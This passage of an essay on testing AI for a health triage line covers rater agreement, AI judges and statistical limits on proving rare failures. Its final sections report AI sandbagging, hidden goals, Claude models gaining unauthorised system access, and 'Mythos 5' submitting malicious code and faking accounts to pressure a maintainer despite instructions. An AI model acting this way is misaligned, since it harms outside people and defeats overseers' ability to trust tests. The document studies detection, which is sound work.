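Expert raters can fall far short of these thresholds. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practising together, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and under a common guideline anything below 0.40 is poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

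Agreement was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

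Each rater applied a clear standard, and the rating scale allowed both, so their disagreement on this quality came mainly from the concept being rated rather than from carelessness. Jafari and colleagues also argue that the raters hold different clinical philosophies, which more training could reconcile only by pressing someone to give up a defensible view.

Bentley and colleagues got much better agreement with a more concrete scale. Their clinicians filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and reached an alpha of 0.77. The form's writers had also settled the question that divided the psychiatrists by classing a failure to remind users that they are talking to an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. This made it possible for the clinicians to agree, but it didn't show that the stricter psychiatrist was wrong.

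The comparison is imperfect because all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the evaluation, and the two studies used different statistics on different material. The psychiatrists' other low agreement scores are harder to explain. They rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The ICC also falls when the answers barely differ, and one psychiatrist's harm scores averaged more than 4.7 out of 5.

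Hiring more raters would make the average steadier. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) estimated the reliability of expert ratings of simulated counselling sessions at 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert on most scales, and at 0.79 to 0.84 for a panel's average. But if one psychiatrist gives a 2 on boundaries and another gives a 4, the average of 3 reflects neither one's opinion. The health line would do better to replace "handled the call safely" with questions such as "did the assistant ask about breathing?" Where doctors still disagree, such as over whether every young adult with chest pain needs an ambulance, a named clinician should set the policy before the rating starts.

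### AI judges

Clinicians are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the rater. The four AI judges that Bentley and colleagues tested each gave very consistent ratings over five runs (alpha 0.92 to 0.98). Their agreement with the clinicians' majority view was lower but still good (0.77 to 0.82). *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same evaluation, credits narrower questions with helping clinicians and AI judges agree.

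AI judges agree less closely with people on some other scales. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa between three AI judges and the human consensus was 0.66, but for single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A health line that saw only the average wouldn't know which criteria it could leave to an AI judge.

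Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Of the four judges Bentley and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed best with the clinicians (alpha 0.82) but caught the smallest share of the behaviour they considered highly dangerous (77.4%). GPT-5.2 agreed slightly less (0.78) but caught 84.9%. The differences are small, but a health line that chose its judge by alpha alone would have picked one that missed more of the highly dangerous behaviour.

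### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Raters can agree because they share a mistake. If transcription software turns "I can't feel my arm" into "I can feel my arm", every doctor who reads the transcript may approve the advice to stay at home, even though the caller could be having a stroke.

Automatic scoring can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris". It accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

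τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, had a similar problem. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks. The scoring program compares the final state of a database with the expected one, so an idle agent passes whenever the right outcome is to leave the database alone. Rerunning the test wouldn't reveal this problem of construct validity. A set of triage calls that contained only emergencies would have the same weakness, because an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would pass.

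### Another laboratory

A second laboratory may get a different result because it uses different prompts, settings or judges. *Evaluation Cards* analysed more than 100,000 published results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

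When laboratories do disagree, readers often can't find out why. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to publish at least the exact prompt template, the model's settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining scores. The health line could check whether the developer's documentation is complete by asking an outside laboratory to rerun the test using only that documentation.

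### Do the losses multiply?

A score from simulated calls depends on the tasks, the simulated callers and the judging, and all of these can be flawed at once. Caban proposes an upper limit on the validity of the whole:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

V₁ is how closely the test tasks match the ones that matter, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real people, and V₃ is how well the judging agrees with an independent reference. Each runs from 0 to 1. If the values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is their product, 0.42, which is well below the lowest of the three. Caban advises against basing a consequential decision on a test at 0.50 or below unless someone has validated it independently.

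Caban calls the model a heuristic and says that the limit is not a proved theorem. The model assumes that failures are independent, which makes a large difference to the result. Suppose the three stages leave 70%, 80% and 75% of test calls sound. If failures are independent, 42% of calls remain sound after all three stages. But failures may overlap, since a confused caller may be hard to script, simulate and judge. With as much overlap as possible, 70% of calls remain sound. With as little as possible, only 25% do (0.70 + 0.80 + 0.75 − 2).

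The stages might be linked if, for example, models from the same company write the tasks, play the users and judge the results. Caban argues that shared biases would then make the true validity even lower, so the product of V₁, V₂ and V₃ would still be an upper limit. The 70% case shows that the product needn't be an upper limit, at least if we read the numbers as shares of calls. It's also unclear what the product measures, because V₁ comes from a distance between two distributions, V₂ is a correlation and V₃ is a measure of agreement.

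Caban couldn't calculate the total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations because none had a usable figure for judging. The health line should still measure all three stages, because a good result at one is little evidence of good results at the others. Reporting the three results separately would be safer than multiplying them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The health line can calculate the effect of judging errors more exactly if it knows how often its judge is wrong. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are unsafe, and an AI judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and clears 98% of safe ones. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are unsafe, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe answers, which is 198. The judge therefore flags 288 answers as unsafe, or 2.88%, and about 69% of those flags are false (198/288).

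Let *p* be the true unsafe rate, *q* the rate the judge reports, *Se* (sensitivity) the share of unsafe answers it catches and *Sp* (specificity) the share of safe answers it clears. Then q = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp), and solving for *p* gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01.

This recovers the true 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

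When unsafe answers are rare, the calculated unsafe rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, the share of safe answers it clears. If staff wrongly believed this was 97.5%, they would calculate an unsafe rate of 0.4%, and if they believed it was 98.5%, they would get 1.6%. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less here, since using 80% instead of 90% gives 1.1%.

Both figures also have to be measured on the assistant under test. When Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, its agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations for each chatbot, but the health line should recheck its judge's agreement with clinicians if it changes the model behind the assistant.

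The correction is barely usable at the health line's standard. If the assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 emergency calls, a million calls contain 100 failures. The judge catches 90 of them and falsely flags nearly 20,000 good calls. The measured failure rate is then 2.009%, compared with 2% for a perfect assistant. Even a tiny error in the estimate of the judge's specificity would change the result by more than that difference.

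Doctors could instead review all the flagged calls and confirm the 90 real failures. Dividing 90 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 gives the total of 100. To measure that sensitivity, the health line would need a separate set of calls that doctors already know the assistant mishandled, because a random sample of the calls the judge cleared would rarely include any of the ten failures it missed.

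## How much testing a low failure rate requires

The health line wants the assistant to tell fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergency callers to stay at home. Even if the test calls are realistic and the doctors who judge them agree, a small test can't show that the assistant meets this target, because an assistant that fails far more often could pass by luck.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant handles *n* emergency calls without an error. If its failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent of each other, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes the probability 5%:

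(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An assistant with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through.

For the developer's 500 textbook cases, the limit is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. Even if textbook cases were just like phone calls, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate 60 times what the health line allows. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the assistant has to handle about 29,960 emergency calls (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999) without an error. If it makes one error, the total rises to about 47,400, because an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of making at most one error in that many calls.

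The table gives rounded figures for other failure rates. The last column assumes that the line takes 1,000 calls a day and that one in twenty is an emergency.

| Failure rate to rule out | Emergency calls, no errors | Emergency calls, one error | Time to collect the calls if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 20 months |
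| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 164 years |

These are the smallest tests that can support the claim, and assistants that meet the requirement will often fail them. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 calls has half the failure rate the health line allows, but it has only a 22% chance of handling 29,960 calls without an error. An assistant with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance. If the health line plans for 47,400 calls and allows up to one error, the chances of passing rise to 31% and 92%.

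The health line has to choose its test plan beforehand. If it intends to stop at 29,960 calls but continues to 47,400 after seeing an error, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Mayo counts this kind of flexible stopping against a claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the requirement that critical systems in civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and they consider it reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

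By the 3/n rule, showing by testing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. They then examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests.

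Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

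Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, engineers would probably see none in a hundred years of testing and might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

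Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets their requirement. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. The health line could run thousands of simulated calls at once, but somebody would still have to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the software.

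Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When *t* equals t₀, this is one half, so after a billion hours without a failure there is only an even chance of another billion. Other kinds of evidence can justify more confidence. Aviation, for example, relies heavily on evidence about how engineers built the software. But Littlewood and Strigini thought that even all the evidence combined would fall well short of the strictest requirements.

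They recommended designing the surrounding system to depend less on the software. At the time, British nuclear industry guidelines didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, the same rate as the health line's target.

Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible, so the limit was increasingly whether people could trust the simulation and the judging of its results.

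### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Fleets such as Waymo's have since grown, but largely by carrying passengers, so companies collect much of this evidence after deployment.

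Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' rate, the number of miles is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

The figure 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that are 20% safer than people, the test would require about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same fleet. The health line would have a similar problem showing that the assistant was 20% better than its nurses. If the nurses miss 1 emergency in 1,000, it would need about 124,000 emergency calls. Showing that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 error-free calls.

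Counting crashes instead of deaths would shorten the test, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from being fatal, and about a million crash-free miles would show that autonomous cars crash no more often than human drivers do. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

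The health line could similarly count calls in which the assistant failed to ask about breathing. It would then be assuming that these omissions lead to missed emergencies about as often as nurses' omissions do.

### When the assumptions fail

Thomas's objection applies to every calculation so far. The bound assumes that the calls are independent and come from the operating profile, that the system stays the same, and that staff notice every error.

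Calls may not be independent if they share a script. Suppose volunteers make 30,000 calls by repeating 300 scripts a hundred times each. If the assistant handles a given script the same way every time, this is a test of only 300 calls, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Errors in real calls can also cluster, for instance when a phone network fault garbles a whole evening's calls. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

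If the test calls don't match the operating profile, the bound doesn't apply to the people who will actually call. Suppose 2% of emergency calls come from children and the test leaves them out. If the assistant misses 1 in 100 of the children's emergencies, those misses alone come to 2 per 10,000 emergency calls, twice the permitted rate, even if it makes no errors in the test. A test with the right mix of calls still only bounds the average miss rate across all callers. To show that the assistant meets the standard for children, the health line would need to test it on about 30,000 emergency calls from children.

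The operating profile is useless against an adversary. Suppose a prankster wants to send ambulances to a neighbour's house, and 1 in 10,000 randomly worded attempts succeeds. A program that makes 20,000 attempts has an 86% chance of finding at least one wording that works, which the prankster can then reuse or post online. For this threat, the health line should measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs, because the failure rate on ordinary calls doesn't limit the damage.

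A test result also applies only to the version tested. If the developer fixes the assistant after an error, the health line can't extend the same test to 47,400 calls, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. A routine update of the underlying language model raises the same problem. At 50 emergency calls a day, a 20-month test would span several models.

Unnoticed errors increase the number of calls a test needs. If staff detect 90% of errors, the test needs about 33,300 calls (29,960/0.9) with no detected errors. If they can find out what happened to only half the callers who stayed at home, it needs about 59,900. If nobody would ever notice a certain type of error, no number of calls will rule it out.

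### Starting from a belief

The 95% in the zero-failure bound means that an assistant that doesn't meet the standard would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that an assistant that passed meets the standard. To calculate that probability, an assessor also has to state how likely the assistant was, before the test, to meet the standard.

Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to driverless cars, but the steps are the same for the health line.

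The assessor starts with a single belief, such as 90% confidence (θ) that the assistant fails no more than once in a million emergency calls (ε). Many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. When the test finds no failures, that prior puts the whole 90% at exactly one in a million, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the standard of 1 in 10,000, because an assistant that narrowly misses the standard is the hardest kind of bad assistant to detect.

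After *n* calls without an error, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives about 7,500 calls, a quarter of the usual number. An assessor who began with 50% confidence would need about 29,700 calls, and one who began with 10% about 51,900. For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are required with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million with 10%, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million.

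The reduction in testing comes entirely from the initial belief. Somebody who was already 95% confident wouldn't need to test the assistant at all. So the health line needs a good reason to be 90% confident that an AI system misses fewer than one emergency in a million. Zhao and colleagues have in mind cars with a simple, separate safety system that engineers can check by conventional methods. A fixed rule that passes every caller with chest pain to a nurse would be a comparable safeguard, but it wouldn't cover enough emergencies to justify that much confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of the driverless-car paper, states that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

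The method can also carry evidence over from one version to the next. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and then gets a software update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident of this, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The second figure is higher than the original 69 million because 69 million was enough only given a strong belief about the old version, and the assessor has a weaker belief about the new one. By the same calculation, a triage assistant that had passed after 7,500 calls would need about 2,100 more after an update at 99% confidence, and about 19,300 at 80%.

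### When a perfect record lowers confidence

A long run of perfect results can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor has any doubt about the test itself. Salako and Zhao (2022) show this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding doubt about whether the tests are independent to conservative Bayesian inference.

A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the assistant fails no more than once in 100,000 emergency calls. The assessor gives a 24% probability that it fails once in 10,000 calls and the test works properly, and a 1% probability that it fails that often but the test can't reveal it, because the calls are too easy or nobody notices the errors. The assessor's guaranteed confidence that the assistant meets the standard rises from 75% to 97.5% after 50,000 calls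 with no observed failures, but falls to 34% after 500,000.

An assistant that fails on average once in 100,000 calls has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500,000 calls without an error, so a perfect record over that many calls is suspicious. A broken test would very likely produce a perfect record however bad the assistant was. Salako and Zhao found that in some cases a record with a few failures justifies more confidence than a perfect one.

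This worst-case result depends on what the assessor thinks is possible. If the assessor thinks the system might have no faults, as with a very simple reactor shutdown program, a perfect record can't undermine confidence in this way. Nobody can plausibly believe that a language model might have no faults. A health line with 50,000 perfect calls would therefore do better to check that its test can detect errors than to collect another 450,000 calls.

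### What the log leaves out

The calculations also depend on what staff record about each error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, but some logs record a failure without recording which kind it was.

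Whether the calculation accounts for the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can make a very large difference. In one example, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the calculation accounts for the type of failure, and about a thousandth as many if it doesn't. With a weaker initial belief, no number of correct decisions can restore the confidence.

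"Failures are rare" can mean different things. An assessor might believe it because the software almost never fails to intervene, even if it sometimes intervenes needlessly. One failure to intervene is then strong evidence against that belief, but the assessor can't identify it from a log that records only "failure". When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result.

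The figures are illustrative worst cases, and no health line will ever handle 900 billion calls. But it takes little effort to record whether each error was a missed emergency or an unnecessary ambulance.

### Are modest failure rates enough?

Most uses of AI don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. An office that will accept one bad letter in a hundred can test an AI drafting tool on 300 letters. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can measure low and moderate reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons fail often enough. So the 1993 papers are no reason to give up on testing AI systems in general.

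A low failure rate can still do a lot of harm if enough people use the system. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations does so 1,000 times a day if it has 10 million daily conversations. The company therefore needs a lower failure rate than the health line, even though each user would face the same risk at the same rate.

The health line's target is near the limit of what it can test. Judging 30,000 calls at ten minutes each would take doctors 5,000 hours, or about three years of one doctor's working time, and they would have to repeat much of that work for a new model. A target of 1 in 1,000 would require a tenth as many calls.

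The nurse who checks the assistant's advice might make up the difference. If the assistant misses 1 emergency in 1,000 and she catches nine out of ten of its errors, together they miss 1 in 10,000. The health line could establish the assistant's rate with 95% confidence from about 3,000 error-free calls. To establish the nurse's rate with the same confidence, it could show her 29 calls in which the assistant was wrong and require her to catch every error. It could then be at least 90% confident in both rates.

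It is hard to find 29 errors that resemble the assistant's real mistakes. They need to be realistic because the nurse may misjudge the same calls the assistant does, just as separately written programs fail on the same inputs. If the assistant has handled 3,000 calls without an error, the health line has no real mistakes to show her, and invented ones may be easier to spot.

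## Whether the test would find a fault that is there

When the nurse is shown 29 calls that the assistant got wrong, the test is of the nurse as a checker, not of the assistant. An AI evaluation is also a checker and can be tested the same way. Its *detection rate* is the probability that it flags a fault when the fault is present, and its *false alarm rate* is the probability that it flags a fault when the fault is absent.

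Suppose the health line's managers think there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a serious hidden fault, such as playing down chest pain in callers who have been drinking. They commission an evaluation with a false alarm rate of 10%, and the result is clean. If the detection rate is 90%, the chance that the assistant has the fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

If the detection rate is 30%, a clean result only lowers the chance that the assistant is faulty from 20% to about 16%. If the detection rate is 10%, the chance stays at 20%, because the evaluation is as likely to flag a sound assistant as a faulty one. Managers who don't know the detection rate can't tell how much a clean result should reassure them.

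### Counting planted flaws

Engineers directly measure how often inspectors find cracks in metal parts. They prepare parts with flaws of known size and position, mix them with sound parts, and give them to inspectors who don't know which are which. They then count how many flaws the inspectors find using their normal procedure.

A common standard is 90% detection with 95% confidence, and the shortest trial that can show it has 29 flaws. An inspector whose true detection rate is only 90% has a probability of 0.9^29, or about 0.047, of finding all of them. With 28 flaws the probability would be 0.052, just over the 5% limit. If the inspector misses one flaw, the trial needs 46, because

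0.9^46 + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9^45 ≈ 0.048.

Good inspectors often fail the shortest trial, much as good assistants often fail a test that allows no errors. The organisers have to choose the trial's size beforehand.

| Misses allowed | Planted flaws needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
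| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

The organisers include sound parts because an inspector who declared every part cracked would otherwise pass. Clearing all 29 sound parts shows, with the same confidence, that the inspector's false alarm rate is below 10%.

The flaws also have to be realistic. A machine-cut slot is usually easier to find than a crack that grew through years of vibration, so engineers often grow real cracks in their test parts by loading them repeatedly.

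The health line could ask one team to build 29 faulty versions of the assistant and 29 sound ones, and a second team to evaluate all 58 without knowing which were faulty. One faulty version might give too little weight to symptoms that a relative describes, and another might lose track when callers correct themselves. The faults need to differ, because if all 29 versions played down chest pain, the trial would measure only how well the evaluation detects that one fault.

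### Small cracks and rare faults

Inspectors find long cracks more easily than short ones, so aircraft engineers plot the probability of detection (POD) against crack size. A common form of the curve is

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = α + β ln a,

where *a* is the length of the crack and the engineers estimate α and β from the hits and misses in a trial. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. With *a* in millimetres, α is then 0 and β is ln 9 / ln 2, or about 3.17. The curve predicts that they will find 10% of 0.5 mm cracks and 99% of 4 mm cracks.

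Because the trial contains a limited number of cracks, the engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the curve. They find the crack length at which this limit reaches 90%, written a₉₀/₉₅, which in this example would be somewhat more than 2 mm. They use this length, rather than that of the smallest crack anyone has found, to schedule the next inspection. They assume that inspectors may have missed any shorter crack, and inspect again before such a crack could grow to a dangerous length.

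People can greatly overestimate how many faults a test will find. In the 1970s, a US Air Force programme nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel" took parts with known cracks from base to base, and technicians found far fewer of the cracks than the Air Force had assumed they would.

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of crack length is how often a fault shows. If a fault spoils a fraction *f* of calls at random and the testers notice every bad answer, a test of 500 calls will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − f)^500. This probability is 99% for a fault that affects 1 call in 100, 39% for 1 in 1,000 and 5% for 1 in 10,000. The test has a 90% chance of revealing a fault that affects about 1 call in 220.

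The comparison does not hold for faults that need a trigger. If the assistant goes wrong only when two people talk on the same line, and every test call has one speaker, the testers will not find the fault however many calls they make.

### Error rates in the crime laboratory

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets and bite marks and tell courts whether two samples have the same source. For decades, many of them cited their training and experience as evidence that they were right. In 2016, President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* that neither experience nor good professional practice could replace measured error rates. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, the council asked for studies in which many examiners compare samples whose true source the organisers know.

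The council found two suitable studies of fingerprints. In one, by the FBI, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600, with a 95% upper limit of about 1 in 300. In the other, by the Miami-Dade police, they did so in 42 of 995, or about 1 in 24, although 35 of the 42 may have been clerical mistakes. For bite marks, the council found no adequate evidence that examiners could identify the source.

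The US Justice Department later disputed that such studies are the only way to validate a forensic method. Other evidence may well help validate a method, but nobody can state an error rate without checking results against known answers. The gap between the two fingerprint studies also shows that an error rate applies to the people and procedure tested, so a laboratory can't assume the FBI's figure holds for its own work.

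The examiners in these studies knew they were taking part in a test, and people may be more careful when they know that. The council therefore encouraged laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework.

### Hidden faults in AI models

AI researchers now run similar trials called auditing games. One team trains a model to have a specific fault, and another team examines it without knowing what the fault is.

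In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave the model to four teams to examine. Three teams identified the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not. This result is encouraging, but because all four teams examined the same model, it gives a rough idea of how many teams would find this fault and almost no evidence of how many different faults one team would find.

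Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers had an AI agent audit the same model on its own. The agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel attempts.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also measured false alarms. Sandbagging means concealing ability during a test. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three had only odd, harmless habits. To prove that each planted fault was real, the red team had to show that supplying a password raised the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on one or more tasks. A "blue team" of similar size then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

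The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

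In the first phase, the blue team flagged one of the two faulty models and all of the sound ones. If these rates were accurate, a flag would be evidence that a model was sound. But flagging one faulty model out of two is compatible with any detection rate from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from an easier practice game) and a single blue team are too few for an estimate.

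A trial large enough for the 90% standard, with 29 faulty and 29 sound models, would take 1,856 hours at the first phase's pace of 32 person-hours per model. That is roughly a year of one person's work. The resulting detection rate would apply only to evaluators with similar time and access. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers have limited outside evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results within very short deadlines. The health line couldn't use a detection rate from a month's work to determine what the same evaluators could find in three days.

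### From planted faults to natural ones

A planted fault may be harder or easier to find than one that develops by accident. Taylor and colleagues think theirs could be harder to find because the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing, where the blue team might have noticed. But it may be easier to bring out the full ability of these models than that of a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training. Both sandbagging models in the final game also came from one base model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike most phone calls.

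Evaluators can partly check a test by seeing whether it finds known natural faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents again, but no others as serious.

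The search found all four known incidents, which shows with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 47% (0.05^(1/4)). That estimate is generous, since known incidents tend to be easier to find. But the exercise checked the search against real faults, and few evaluations include such a check.

Anthropic's first search failed because it was in the wrong place. A test can also miss a fault because it is run at the wrong time. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because those incidents happened much earlier in development.

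Another natural fault emerged in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by UK AISI. UK AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation and tried two ways of detecting the fault in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

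Researchers gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it carry on with its task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm.

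An evaluation that only asked questions would therefore have missed a fault that was obvious to anyone who watched the model work. If the health line asks the assistant whether a drunk caller with chest pain needs an ambulance, a correct answer doesn't show that the assistant will send one when such a person calls.

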